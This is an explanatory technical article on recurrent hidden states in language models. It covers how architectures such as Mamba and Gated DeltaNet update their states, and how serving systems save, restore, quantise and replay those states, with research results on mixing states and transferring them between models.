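# Recurrent hidden states: can a language model's compressed memory be saved, restored, read and edited?

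## What is a recurrent state?

A recurrent state is a fixed-size block of numbers that a neural network updates at each step of a sequence. In a language model, each step is a token (a word or a piece of a word), and the state holds what the network has kept from the tokens it has already processed. Recurrent neural networks, which work this way, were the usual tool for text until transformers displaced them in the late 2010s. A transformer stores a separate record of every past token instead of a recurrent state. Since about 2020, researchers have designed recurrent layers that train nearly as efficiently as transformers, and several large language models of 2025 and 2026 combine these with transformer layers.

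The state does not grow with the text, so anyone who runs the model can copy it at any point using the same amount of time and memory. Such a copy, called a snapshot, is attractive for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, because it is a single object of known size that might show what the model has retained of a long document. Whether it does depends on how each token changes the state and how the model uses the state to process later tokens.

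### The general recurrence

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *StateX*, describe a recurrent layer with two rules, one for updating the state and one for querying it:

Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(Sₜ, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector (a list of numbers) that enters the layer at token t, Sₜ is the state after that token, and yₜ is the layer's output. Training sets the weights inside f and g. While the model reads a text, those weights stay the same and only the state changes.

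Neither rule uses earlier inputs directly, so a token from a thousand steps back can affect yₜ only through Sₜ₋₁. If two different texts leave the layer in exactly the same state, the same later inputs will produce the same outputs from that layer after either text.

A language model stacks dozens of layers, each with its own state, and the input to a higher layer already contains what the lower layers read from theirs. The states of all the layers together are therefore a purely recurrent model's only channel from the past, apart from a small buffer of recent inputs that many designs add. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, treat storing the context in a state as a compression problem. Attention, the transformer's mechanism, both works well and takes a lot of compute because it does not compress the context at all. A recurrent layer takes little compute per token, but how well it works depends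 on how well it compresses the context. In two 1.3-billion-parameter models that Shen and colleagues examined, the state held fewer than 2% as many numbers as the model had weights.

### Four designs

In a classic recurrent network the state is a vector h, and the update is nonlinear:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

W and U are learned matrices, and tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector c and a set of gates. In the form that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give:

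cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates f, i and o are vectors with entries between 0 and 1, and g is the candidate for new content. The layer computes all four from xₜ and hₜ₋₁. Each entry of f sets how much of the matching number in c is kept, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1. The state of an LSTM is the pair of c and h, so a copy of h alone is incomplete.

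The LSTM's gates depend on the previous hidden state, hₜ₋₁, so training has to process a text one token at a time. Modern designs compute their gates from the current input only, which lets them process a whole sequence in parallel during training (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024, *Gated Delta Networks*).

Linear attention reaches a recurrent state from the other direction, by simplifying a transformer. In attention, each token produces three vectors through learned matrices: a key k, a value v and a query q. The output for a token is an average of the values so far, and the weight on each value grows with the exponential of the match between its key and the current query. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced that exponential with a plain dot product of transformed keys and queries. The query then factors out of the sum over past tokens. What remains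 is a running total, which the layer can update at each step instead of keeping every key and value. Their version also keeps a second running total, of keys alone, to normalise the average. Many successors leave out the normaliser and the transformation, and the result is very short:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

The state is now a matrix, with one row per entry of the key and one column per entry of the value. The term k vᵀ is an outer product, the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of k times the b-th entry of v. It is the token's write. The second line is the read, and it expands into

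oₜ = Σᵢ (kᵢ · qₜ) vᵢ

so the query retrieves every stored value at once, each weighted by how well its key matches. Suppose all keys have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another. A query equal to the third key then returns exactly the third value. When keys overlap, it returns a mixture. A write generally spreads over the whole matrix, and no row or column belongs to a particular token, which matters a good deal for anyone who hopes to find a fact at a fixed place in a snapshot.

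Mamba comes from state space models, a family of equations that engineers long used for control and signal processing. For each channel of the input it keeps a short vector h:

hₜ = Āₜ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Earlier models of this family applied the same matrices at every token. Gu and Dao made B, C and a step size Δ depend on the current input. The decay Ā is exp(ΔA), where A is learned and negative. A large Δ erases the old state and writes in the current token, while a Δ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged and keeps the token out. They tested the change on a task where the model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. The architecture got 18.3% right with constant dynamics and 97.0% with input-dependent dynamics.

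Mamba-2, from Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, reduces the decay to one number per token for each head, a head being one of several recurrences that run side by side in a layer. It also widens each head from a single channel to, typically, 64 or 128. The authors accept a slight loss of expressive power for much faster training. In the notation of attention, with B as the key, x as the value and C as the query, Mamba-2 is linear attention with a decay:

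Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + Δₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

The factor αₜ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input. Each later step multiplies what a token wrote by this factor. If α stays at 0.99, about 37% of what the token wrote remains after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. Everything in the head fades at the same rate, whether or not it will be needed.

Adding and fading still leave a problem when the same key comes up twice. Say a head stores the value 3 under some key of length 1, and a later token should replace it with 5. Plain addition gives 8. The delta rule first reads what the state holds under the key and then writes only the correction, scaled by a write strength β between 0 and 1. With β = 1 the state returns 5 afterwards, and with β = 0.5 it returns 4. Gated DeltaNet, the design of Yang and colleagues, puts a decay in front of this correction. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*,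 set out the sequence, which amounts to:

Rₜ = Dₜ Sₜ₋₁

Sₜ = Rₜ + βₜ kₜ (vₜ − Rₜᵀ kₜ)ᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

Rₜ is the part of the old state that remains after the gate Dₜ is applied, and the bracket holds the difference between the new value and the value Rₜ returns for the key. In Gated DeltaNet, Dₜ is a single factor for the whole head. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which gives each key channel, and so each row of the matrix, its own factor. Some rows can then keep their content for a long time while others lose it quickly. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that if all the factors are equal, the update is the same as Gated DeltaNet's.

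The delta rule can also be read as gradient descent, the standard method for training networks. *OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each write as one step of gradient descent on the squared error between the value the state returns for a key and the value it should return. On this view, the state is a small linear model that the layer fits as it processes the text. The keys and values are vectors from learned projections, and nothing requires them to correspond to names, dates or anything else a person would recognise, so the equations do not support calling the state a lookup table of facts.

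Two snapshots of equal size can preserve quite different parts of the same text, depending on the model's update rule. Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on the same data and tested whether they could retrieve one item hidden in a long text. In 8,000 tokens of repetitive synthetic filler, Mamba-2 retrieved the item in 30.4% of cases, DeltaNet (the delta rule without decay) in 98.8% and Gated DeltaNet in 91.8%. In 4,000 tokens of real essays, DeltaNet dropped to 18.6%, against 56.2% for Mamba-2 and 92.2% for Gated DeltaNet. They argue that decay loses old content even when the state has room for it, while a state without decay fills up with clutter that it cannot clear.

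### What else a running model holds

The recurrent state is easy to confuse with other numbers that exist while a model runs.

| Quantity | Contents | Growth with the text | Passes to the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | a running summary of the text so far, one for each recurrent layer | none | yes |
| Convolution state | the last few inputs of a recurrent layer | none | yes |
| KV cache | a key and a value for every past token, for each attention layer | one entry per token | yes |
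| Residual stream | the vector for the current token | none | no |

The residual stream is the model's working vector for one token. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a prediction, and the next token starts with a new one. Researchers developed many interpretability tools for this vector. These tools may not work on a matrix-valued state, which has a different shape and whose content reaches the residual stream only through a query.

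The convolution state is a small buffer outside S that holds the latest inputs to a short convolution, which the model needs to compute the next output. Many recurrent layers use such a convolution, a weighted sum over a few consecutive tokens, to mix each token with its immediate neighbours before the main update. Gated DeltaNet applies it to the queries, keys and values. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), which analyses Mamba-2, calls the result a local memory.

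Most large models with recurrent layers also have attention layers, so they keep a KV cache as well as a recurrent state. These hybrid models include attention because it improves retrieval. On six tasks that require finding details in real documents, the Gated DeltaNet model of Yang and colleagues averaged 30.6% and a comparable transformer averaged 37.0%. Two hybrids with attention over a window of recent tokens reached 39.0% and 40.1%.

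Zhang and colleagues released Kimi Linear in October 2025. It has 48 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token, and combines Kimi Delta Attention with full attention layers. Its developers report that it needs up to 75% less KV cache than a model with full attention throughout. Qwen's hybrids use Gated DeltaNet, and new versions have followed quickly. In 2026, Yao and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3.8-27B and treated Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 as additional cases. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, IBM's Granite 4 and Falcon-H1 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi all first appeared in 2025 and pair attention with Mamba-2 layers. In all these models, the recurrent layers still depend on their states, but the attention layers can look up past tokens in the KV cache, so a snapshot of the recurrent states alone doesn't capture all the information available to the model.

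### Tools for examining a state

At each step, a language model produces a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers often compare two sets of probabilities P and Q, such as those from before and after someone altered the state, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the sum over all tokens of P log(P/Q), which is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they differ more. For a choice between two tokens, if P is 90% and 10% and Q is 50% each, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.51, so the order matters.

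A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains on internal activations (the numbers a network computes while it runs) to predict a labelled property, such as whether the text so far is in French. A lens maps an activation to a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to choose properties in advance. Probes and lenses don't change the model's computation. In an intervention, the researcher overwrites, removes or swaps part of the state, lets the model continue, and measures the effect on the logits or the text.

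### Present, decodable, used

A piece of content, such as a city named early in a document, is present in the state if the state differs systematically according to which city the text named, so that some function, however complicated, could recover the name. This does not depend on any particular method of reading the state. A write that has decayed to a few hundred-thousandths of its original size may still be present in exact arithmetic but be lost when a computer rounds the numbers it stores.

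Whether an outsider can decode the city depends on the decoder, and a simple probe may fail where a larger one succeeds. But a large probe with plenty of training data can also succeed when the state has lost the city's name, by inferring it from other content such as a river or a local newspaper. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a comparison that shows how accurate such guessing would be.

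A model uses information in its state when that information affects the model's own behaviour. The read equation shows that information can be decodable without being used. Suppose the value for the city is stored under a key at right angles to every query that the rest of the text produces. A probe with access to the full matrix can recover the value perfectly, yet the value contributes nothing to any of those reads. Parts of real states also differ in how much they affect the output, though less sharply. Yao and colleagues sorted the rows of the state into eight groups by their estimated effect on the layer's output, then stored one group at a time with only 4 bits per number. Reducing the precision of groups with higher estimates generally hurt the model's predictions more. This is evidence about rows, not specific content. To show that a model uses the name of a city, one has to change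 that name in the state and find the change in what the model writes next.

A probe can fail even when the state contains the content and the model uses it. For example, if a state stores two independent yes-or-no facts as two separate numbers, no linear probe can reliably detect whether the facts agree, but the nonlinear layers above can compute this and use the result.

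## Can a state be saved, restored and used elsewhere?

A program can save a recurrent state by copying a block of memory and restore it by writing the copy back. Whether the model then continues as if uninterrupted depends on what else the program saved. Engineers who run hybrid models for many users have worked this out in some detail, because their servers routinely save and restore states to avoid processing the same text twice. A few researchers have also used states in contexts, and even in models, other than those that produced them.

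### What a snapshot must contain

After a state is restored, the continuation is identical if every stored number that later tokens depend on has its old value. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind the open-source serving program SGLang, lists the KV cache, the recurrent state and the convolution state as the three stores for each request to Qwen3.8. The complete session state also includes the position of the next token, which the attention layers use to calculate how far apart two tokens are. Villani (2026) moved states between two Qwen3.5 models in *LatentPort* and also had to restore flags that record whether a layer already has a previous state, because the software runs different code when it has none. If tokens are sampled at random, reproducing the same text also requires the state of the random number generator.

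Before moving any states, Villani checked that each model could resume from its own snapshot. He used 16 texts per model, at lengths from 256 to 2,048 tokens. The logits of the restored runs exactly matched those of the uninterrupted runs.

If a program restores the recurrent state without the KV cache, the attention layers have no past tokens to look up. The convolution state covers only the last few tokens, but losing it causes errors that last longer. In Qwen3.5 each convolution spans four inputs, so the first three tokens after the restoration get wrong queries, keys and values. The wrong keys and values introduce errors into the recurrent state, which stay there until later updates remove them.

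A saved state can also be wrong because serving software usually updates the state in place, overwriting the old one at each token. If a program saves only a reference to that memory, the snapshot changes as soon as the model processes another token. Villani's program therefore gave every installed state its own storage.

Matching output text is weak evidence that a state was restored exactly. *Validating Hybrid-State Cache Recovery for GLM-5.3-Flash with vLLM and LMCache* (2026) warns that a finite run of identical tokens does not establish that the complete state is identical or that future output will be. Slightly different logits can produce the same token many times in a row before they produce different ones. Comparing the logits, or the stored numbers themselves, is a stricter test.

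The same text can leave slightly different states depending on how it is processed. Villani ran a 1,024-token text through a model in a single pass and again in eight chunks, and the logits for the next token differed by up to 0.125. The two schedules are mathematically equivalent, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. He therefore computed each state used to fit his maps in a single pass. The same precaution applies when comparing snapshots from two texts, since a small difference between them may come from the schedule.

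### How large a snapshot is

Qwen3.5-2B, a hybrid with 2 billion parameters, is a convenient example. Qwen's model card describes 24 layers in six groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. A Gated DeltaNet layer has 16 heads of width 128, and each head keeps a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers. The whole recurrent state therefore has

18 × 16 × 128 × 128 = 4,718,592

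numbers, which is the count that Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, report for the states they extracted. At two bytes per number that comes to 9.4 MB. SGLang's documentation gives four bytes as the default, which doubles the size, and offers two bytes as a way to save memory at some cost in accuracy.

The six attention layers each store a key and a value per token, for two heads of width 256. That makes 6,144 numbers, or 12,288 bytes, for each token of text. The KV cache is as large as the two-byte recurrent state after 768 tokens and keeps growing:

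| Tokens in context | Recurrent state | KV cache | KV cache relative to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 9.4 MB | 9.4 MB | 1 |
| 4,096 | 9.4 MB | 50.3 MB | 5.3 |
| 32,768 | 9.4 MB | 403 MB | 43 |
| 262,144 | 9.4 MB | 3,221 MB | 341 |

The last row is the longest context the model natively supports.

The state's size depends on the number and shape of the heads, and only indirectly on the number of parameters. Villani's two models have 4 and 9 billion parameters, but their states are exactly the same size. After 4,096 tokens, the complete session state of either model takes 186 MB: 134 MB of KV cache, 50 MB of recurrent state at four bytes per number, and 1.6 MB of convolution state.

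### What rounding does to a state

A server keeps one recurrent state for every conversation in progress. According to Yao and colleagues, whose STEPQuant method the previous section mentioned, the four-byte states of Qwen3.8-27B take up more memory than the model's weights once SGLang handles 70 requests at a time. That makes it tempting to store each number with fewer bits, a step called quantisation. Yao and colleagues studied the hardest case, in which the program rounds the state again after every token. If Eₜ is the difference between the rounded state and the exact one, then

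Eₜ = Aₜ Eₜ₋₁ + εₜ,  where Aₜ = (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Dₜ

Here I is the identity matrix, εₜ is the new rounding error, and the other symbols are those of the delta rule in the previous section. If keys have a length of at most 1, multiplying by Aₜ never makes the old error larger. The gate shrinks the whole error, and the delta rule also shrinks the part along the current key, because it corrects whatever the state holds there, including errors. An error in a direction that later keys rarely use shrinks only at the rate set by the gate. Half of it is gone after 69 tokens with a gate of 0.99, and after about 6,900 with a gate of 0.9999.

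Measurements on Qwen3.8-27B fit this account. When the states of its 2,304 recurrent heads were stored with 6 bits per number, heads with longer half-lives tended to accumulate larger errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.80. But the equation assumes that the rounded and exact runs receive the same inputs. In a full model, an error in one layer changes the inputs to the layers above it, and a single different token changes the context for every later token. The effect of rounding on answers therefore has to be measured by experiment.

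Yao and colleagues applied plain rounding, with equally spaced levels and the same number of bits everywhere, to Qwen3.8-27B. They averaged its accuracy over seven benchmarks that call for long answers (up to 65,536 tokens) and six that call for short ones:

| Bits per number | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 80.6% | 87.8% |
| 8 | 71.9% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 45.0% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 65.7% |

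The larger losses on long answers could come from errors building up, but the two groups of tasks also differ in difficulty.

STEPQuant uses more bits for heads with large, long-lived errors, keeps about 1.4% of Qwen's heads at 16 bits, and rounds more finely in the rows that affect the output most. The model scored 80.6% on the long tasks with an average of 6.4 bits per number, and 80.5% with 4.6 bits. Most of the 32 bits are evidently unnecessary for these tasks if the rounding errors fall where they are harmless. Those places vary by model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 70.2% with a full-precision state and 54.1% with the 4-bit version of the method.

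Rounding a snapshot only once, when saving it, is a milder case because it introduces a single error into each head. Under the equation above, later updates can only preserve or shrink that error.

### Why software cannot rewind a state

Deleting the last hundred entries of a KV cache restores exactly the cache the model had a hundred tokens earlier, but a recurrent state has no separate entries to delete. In an example from *HiState* (2026), a server has saved a KV cache and a recurrent state after token 7, and a new request matches the old text only up to token 5. The cache entries up to token 5 are still valid, but the server cannot turn the state after token 7 into the state after token 5. Without an earlier snapshot, it has to process the text again from the beginning.

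A snapshot alone is not enough to recover an earlier state. In Mamba-2, each update multiplies the old state by α and adds a write, so undoing it means subtracting the write and dividing by α. This requires the key, value and gate of every token to be undone, and the snapshot contains none of them. Each division also enlarges the rounding error. At α = 0.99, undoing a thousand steps multiplies the error by about 23,000. Some delta-rule updates cannot be undone from the new state at all. With a write strength of 1 and a key of length 1, the update completely removes the old value under that key.

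Going forward works better. As *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) points out, software can reconstruct the state at any position by replaying the inputs that led to it. A saved earlier state shortens the replay. (Replay with a passage left out is also a way to delete that passage from a state, which comes up again in the section on editing.)

### Saving states for later requests

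Chat programs commonly send the whole conversation back to the server at each turn, and thousands of users may share the same opening instructions. Prefix caching saves the results of processing these repeated beginnings, or prefixes, so the server can start from the end of the longest saved prefix that matches a new request. For hybrid models, *Marconi* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the server needs both the KV entries for every token of the prefix and a recurrent state saved exactly where the prefix ends. Without that state, the server can't use the KV entries, because every layer has to resume from the same position.

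Saving the state very often would solve this but use a lot of memory. Pan and colleagues calculated that a single 10,000-token text takes 17.4 GB in a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters if a snapshot is saved every 16 tokens, 3.3 times as much as in a transformer of the same size. Most of those snapshots would never be used. In one of their experiments with a snapshot every 32 tokens, later requests reused 25.0% of the blocks of KV entries but only 0.4% of the saved states.

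The caching system Marconi saves states in two places. One is where a new request branches off from an earlier one, because a beginning shared by two requests will probably appear again. The other is after the last generated token, where the next turn of a conversation usually continues. When memory runs out, Marconi chooses which saved states to delete based on how much computation each would save per byte and how recently a request used it. Depending on the workload, it found on average 4.5 to 34.4 times as many reusable tokens as existing caching systems extended to hybrid models.

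Production software has tended to save at regular intervals. According to *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026), vLLM, another widely used open-source serving program, saves hybrid models' states by default every 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and every 1,568 tokens for Falcon-H1-7B. At these intervals, a state takes as many bytes as the attention entries for the same stretch of text. LMCache, which stores caches outside the serving program, requires this mode for Gated DeltaNet models in vLLM and keeps their recurrent states in separate objects from the attention entries, according to its documentation page *Hybrid Attention Models*. SGLang's default interval is longer, 8,192 tokens according to *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*. SGLang looks up matches in a tree where texts with the same beginning share a branch. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) explains how one tree can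 serve both attention entries and recurrent states, which follow different rules for reuse.

Some operators process the prompt on one machine and generate the answer on another, so they must send the complete session state over a network. vLLM (2026) had to extend its transfer software for hybrid models because the software was designed for a single cache format, while attention and recurrent layers store data of different sizes in different layouts.

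Wang and Wang examined where reusable text ends in four kinds of workload: chats, coding agents, questions about documents, and searches through branching solutions. Between 79% and 100% of reusable tokens belonged to prefixes that ended at the boundary of an earlier turn. A few snapshots saved at these boundaries can therefore cover most of the reusable tokens. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) similarly notes that saving the last state is enough for chats that only add text at the end.

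It is harder to obtain a state in the middle of a prompt. The software processes many tokens in one pass and exposes only the state after the last one, so existing exact methods cut the pass in two, which delays other work. Wang and Wang let the pass run to the end and record the inputs to the recurrent layers along the way. Afterwards they rerun only the recurrence. For Mamba-2, in the previous section's notation and with the step size absorbed into the value, the state h tokens after a saved position c is

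S_{c+h} = (α_{c+1} ⋯ α_{c+h}) S_c + Σⱼ (α_{j+1} ⋯ α_{c+h}) kⱼ vⱼᵀ

where j runs over the tokens after c. The first term is the saved state after h rounds of decay. The second adds up the later writes, each reduced by the decay that came after it. Nothing in the formula requires attention, the feed-forward layers or even the outputs of the recurrent layers, and the delta rule allows a similar calculation. The replay cost 5.8 to 36.9 times less per token than ordinary processing, and the resulting states were identical, bit for bit, to those of an uninterrupted run.

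An interpretability researcher could use the same trick to recover the state at many positions from one recorded pass, but storage limits how many tokens this can cover. For Qwen3.5-9B, the recorded inputs take 363 KiB per token and a snapshot takes 49.1 MiB, so after about 140 tokens the recording is larger than a snapshot.

Approximate methods do not use a saved state. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* proposes suffix replay, which rebuilds the recurrent state from the last few hundred tokens and relies on the recurrent layers making little use of older tokens. When Wang and Wang tested it on contexts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, task accuracy fell by 13–17%, so the recent text alone did not produce an adequate state for those tasks.

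### Undoing rejected guesses

Speculative decoding runs into the same problem on a smaller scale. To speed up generation, a fast predictor proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them together in one pass. If it proposes four tokens and the model accepts only the first two, the software deletes the last two entries from the KV cache, but the recurrent state has already been updated with all four. LMSYS calls this a state-recovery problem.

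One solution is to keep every intermediate state. PyTorch's account of hybrid models in SGLang describes a separate slot for each proposed token, which lets the program continue from the state after the last accepted one. vLLM copies states on the graphics processor for the same purpose, according to its *mamba utils* documentation. For Qwen3.5-2B at four bytes per number, four such states add about 75 MB per request. *ReplaySSM* instead saves the inputs to the recurrent layers, an approach LMSYS has adopted for Qwen3.8. As in the longer replays of Wang and Wang, software can compute the state it needs from an exact earlier state and the exact inputs.

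### Mixing states from different texts

All these systems reuse a state only with the text that produced it. In *State Soup*, Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) asked whether states could also serve as a library of skills. They used the 2.8-billion-parameter version of the original Mamba (Mamba-2.8B). They gave it lists of examples of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, translating English words into French or turning singular nouns into plurals, and saved the state after each list.

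First they tried to find the right state for a new task. Their library held ten states for each of six tasks, all saved after 32 examples. They processed a few fresh examples and looked for the library state closest in direction to the resulting state, comparing only layer 32 of 64. Two examples were enough to identify the task reliably, and for some tasks one was enough. The similarity may come from the vocabulary and format of the examples rather than the rules of the tasks, because states from tasks that the model could not learn also clustered.

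They then split 32 examples into groups, processed each group from a blank state, and averaged the resulting states. With groups of four, the averaged state performed as well as a state built from all 32 examples in one sequence, or slightly better. Mixing in a matching state from the library also improved performance when the model had seen only a few examples of its own. The read equation makes this plausible because, in a single linear layer, querying the average of two states returns the average of their separate outputs. If both states have stored roughly the same relation between questions and answers, the average preserves it.

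In one example, Pióro and colleagues combined a state from a counting task with one from English–French translation, using a weighted mix. The model then continued the count with "quinze", French for fifteen. They had to choose suitable weights to get this result and did not measure how often such combinations work.

An average ignores order, which matters when the two states come from consecutive parts of one document. For that case they used the linearity of the recurrence directly:

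S(first, then second) = S(second alone) + A · S(first alone)

A is the accumulated decay over the second part. If each head's decay were 0.99 per token and the second part were 100 tokens long, one would multiply the first state by 0.37 and add the second. This is exact for a single recurrent layer with given inputs. An LSTM has no such rule, because its gates depend on the previous hidden state.

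The rule is only approximate in a stack of layers. When the model processes the second part alone, the lower layers' outputs contain nothing from the first part. The higher layers therefore receive different inputs than they would in the full document, and compute different gates and writes. Adding the decayed state afterwards cannot correct these differences. Pióro and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 news texts, each cut into three chunks of 100 tokens. They combined the states of the first two chunks and measured how well the model predicted the third. The decay rule did better than plain averaging or using the second chunk alone, but worse than processing the two chunks in order. Their evidence covers one model and short texts, and they call it preliminary.

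### States that come from training

A recurrent layer normally begins a text with a state of zeros. One can instead train the initial state by gradient descent to improve the model's performance on a task, without changing the weights. Young's *S0 Tuning* (2026), which Villani discusses among related methods, learns initial matrices for hybrid models in this way. The RWKV project, which develops purely recurrent language models, calls the technique state tuning. State tuning adds no computation during use, since the model has to load some initial state anyway.

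A trained initial state fades like anything else a layer stores, and delta-rule writes can remove parts of it sooner. Its effect lasts only if some heads decay slowly or early outputs influence later ones. State-offset tuning, a related method, avoids the fading by adding a learned offset at every token.

Training an initial state can give it values that no text would produce. This matters for interpretability because a state that reliably changes a model's behaviour may not correspond to any prompt.

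### Handing a state to a larger model

Villani's main experiment moved a state from one model to another. Qwen3.5-4B processed a text of 4,096 tokens, and Qwen3.5-9B continued from the resulting state without processing those tokens itself. The state fits because both models have 24 Gated DeltaNet layers, each with 32 matrices of 128 by 128. A matching shape does not guarantee that the 9B model can use the state, because its weights are different and its residual stream is wider (4,096 numbers against 2,560). If its queries had no relation to the keys under which the 4B model stored its values, reading the copied state would return a meaningless mixture.

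He translated the KV cache with linear maps that he had fitted on other documents. For the recurrent and convolution states he tried similar maps and also plain copying. The 9B model received the real next token and then predicted 64 further tokens. At each step it received the true previous token, whatever it had predicted, a procedure called teacher forcing. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, so lower is better. Villani used 64 books in one experiment and 64 web documents in another:

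| Starting point of the 9B model | Books | Web documents |
|---|---|---|
| Its own processing of the text | 2.161 | 1.913 |
| No earlier text | 3.246 | 2.842 |
| Translated KV cache only | 3.115 | not tested |
| Everything translated | 2.368 | 2.047 |
| Translated KV cache, other states copied | 2.291 | 2.018 |
| The same with a small trained correction | not tested | 1.989 |
| States from a different document | 3.316 | 3.178 |
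| For comparison: the 4B model continues | 2.307 | 2.042 |

The translated KV cache alone helped little. Adding the translated recurrent and convolution states lowered the score on the books by 0.747, so the model gave the true token about 2.1 times as much probability on a geometric average. The score improved on all 64 books. With the correction, the 9B model scored 0.052 better on the web documents than the 4B model that had processed them.

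Copying the recurrent state worked better than translating it with the fitted maps, although the maps brought its values closer to those the 9B model would have computed itself. On validation texts, the normalised error was 0.50 with the maps and 0.67 with copying. In a separate test on 32 web documents that varied the parts independently, translating the recurrent state still made predictions slightly worse, by 0.028. How close two states are numerically is evidently a poor guide to whether a model will make similar predictions from them. The comparison on the books also changed how he handled the convolution state.

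To find out whether the 9B model was using the content of the text, Villani exchanged the transferred states between documents of equal length. The advantage disappeared, and predictions were worse than with no earlier text at all. The transferred states therefore carried information specific to the document, and the larger model used it. But the exchange replaced the KV cache along with everything else, so it doesn't establish that the recurrent matrices carried that information. (A later section covers experiments that swap the recurrent state and leave the KV cache in place.)

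The improvement of 0.747 is similarly ambiguous. With the KV cache alone, the Gated DeltaNet layers had no recurrent state, no convolution state and no flag marking them as initialised. Villani added all three at once, and his software did not let him install the recurrent and convolution states separately. He attributes the gain to all three together.

The result also fell short of the stricter standard he had set in advance. The corrected 9B model's score was still 0.076 above normal, over the limit of 0.05, and its first choice of token matched its normal one 86.4% of the time, below the required 90%. He tested only one pair of closely related models, in one direction, and never had the 9B model generate text freely, where small errors could compound. Copying may work here because the two models had similar enough training data and methods to develop similar keys and queries. It is still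 an open question whether it works between models with different origins.

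## How much of the past can a state hold in principle?

The 9.4 MB state of Qwen3.5-2B, the example in the previous section, could hold millions of tokens if only the number of bits mattered. Much tighter limits come from how a layer writes to its state, what the model needs for its predictions, and which kinds of update a layer can compute.

### Counting bits

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ different texts of n tokens, and a state that distinguishes all of them needs n log₂ V bits. Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, which comes to about 18 bits per token. The state of the 2-billion-parameter version contains 4,718,592 numbers. At 16 bits each, the longest text that could fit has

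4,718,592 × 16 / 18 ≈ 4.2 million tokens

This is 16 times the longest context the model natively supports.

The calculation treats every sequence of tokens as equally likely, but real text is more predictable and takes fewer bits. On books, Villani's 9-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 2.161, or 3.1 bits per token, so a code based on its predictions could fit about 24 million tokens of such text into the same state. Lower precision reduces the capacity. At 4.6 bits per number, which was enough in one of the tests by Yao and colleagues, the state could hold about 1.2 million arbitrary tokens.

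In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) used the counting argument to prove a limit on copying. A model reads a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of D, then a marker, and must repeat the string. After the marker, its output depends only on its state. If the state has |S| possible settings, the model can produce at most |S| different answers, while Dᴸ strings are equally likely. Its error rate is therefore at least 1 − |S|/Dᴸ. For example, a model with a 10-bit state, which has 1,024 settings, can correctly copy at most 1,024 of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings, or about 5.8%.

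The theorem assumes a finite number of possible states, which is true on any computer. It also assumes that the tokens are uniformly random and that only a perfect copy counts. It holds for any number of weights and any time per update, so a larger network with the same state has the same limit. A hybrid model can exceed that limit because its KV cache grows with the text.

The models that Jelassi and colleagues trained failed long before reaching this bound. A Mamba model with about 160 million parameters learned to copy random strings of up to 50 letters perfectly, but its accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. A transformer with a suitable encoding of positions stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000 tokens. Among pretrained models, a transformer with 410 million parameters copied web text better than a Mamba with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba's state had enough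 bits to store the text. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words, which makes text harder to compress, the largest Mamba copied no strings of length 300 correctly.

The order of the information also matters. In another task, the models had to find a short sequence in a text and output the tokens that followed it. The recurrent models did poorly on texts longer than those in training when the sequence to look for came after the text, but had no trouble when it came first, since they could ignore everything that did not match.

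Large pretrained models do not get the full benefit of this. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) showed two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a person's name, then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. The state has to keep only one phone number, yet accuracy fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. The researchers then removed the word but, only at the tokens of the phone number, used the gate values from the run that included it. Accuracy rose almost as high as it had with the word.

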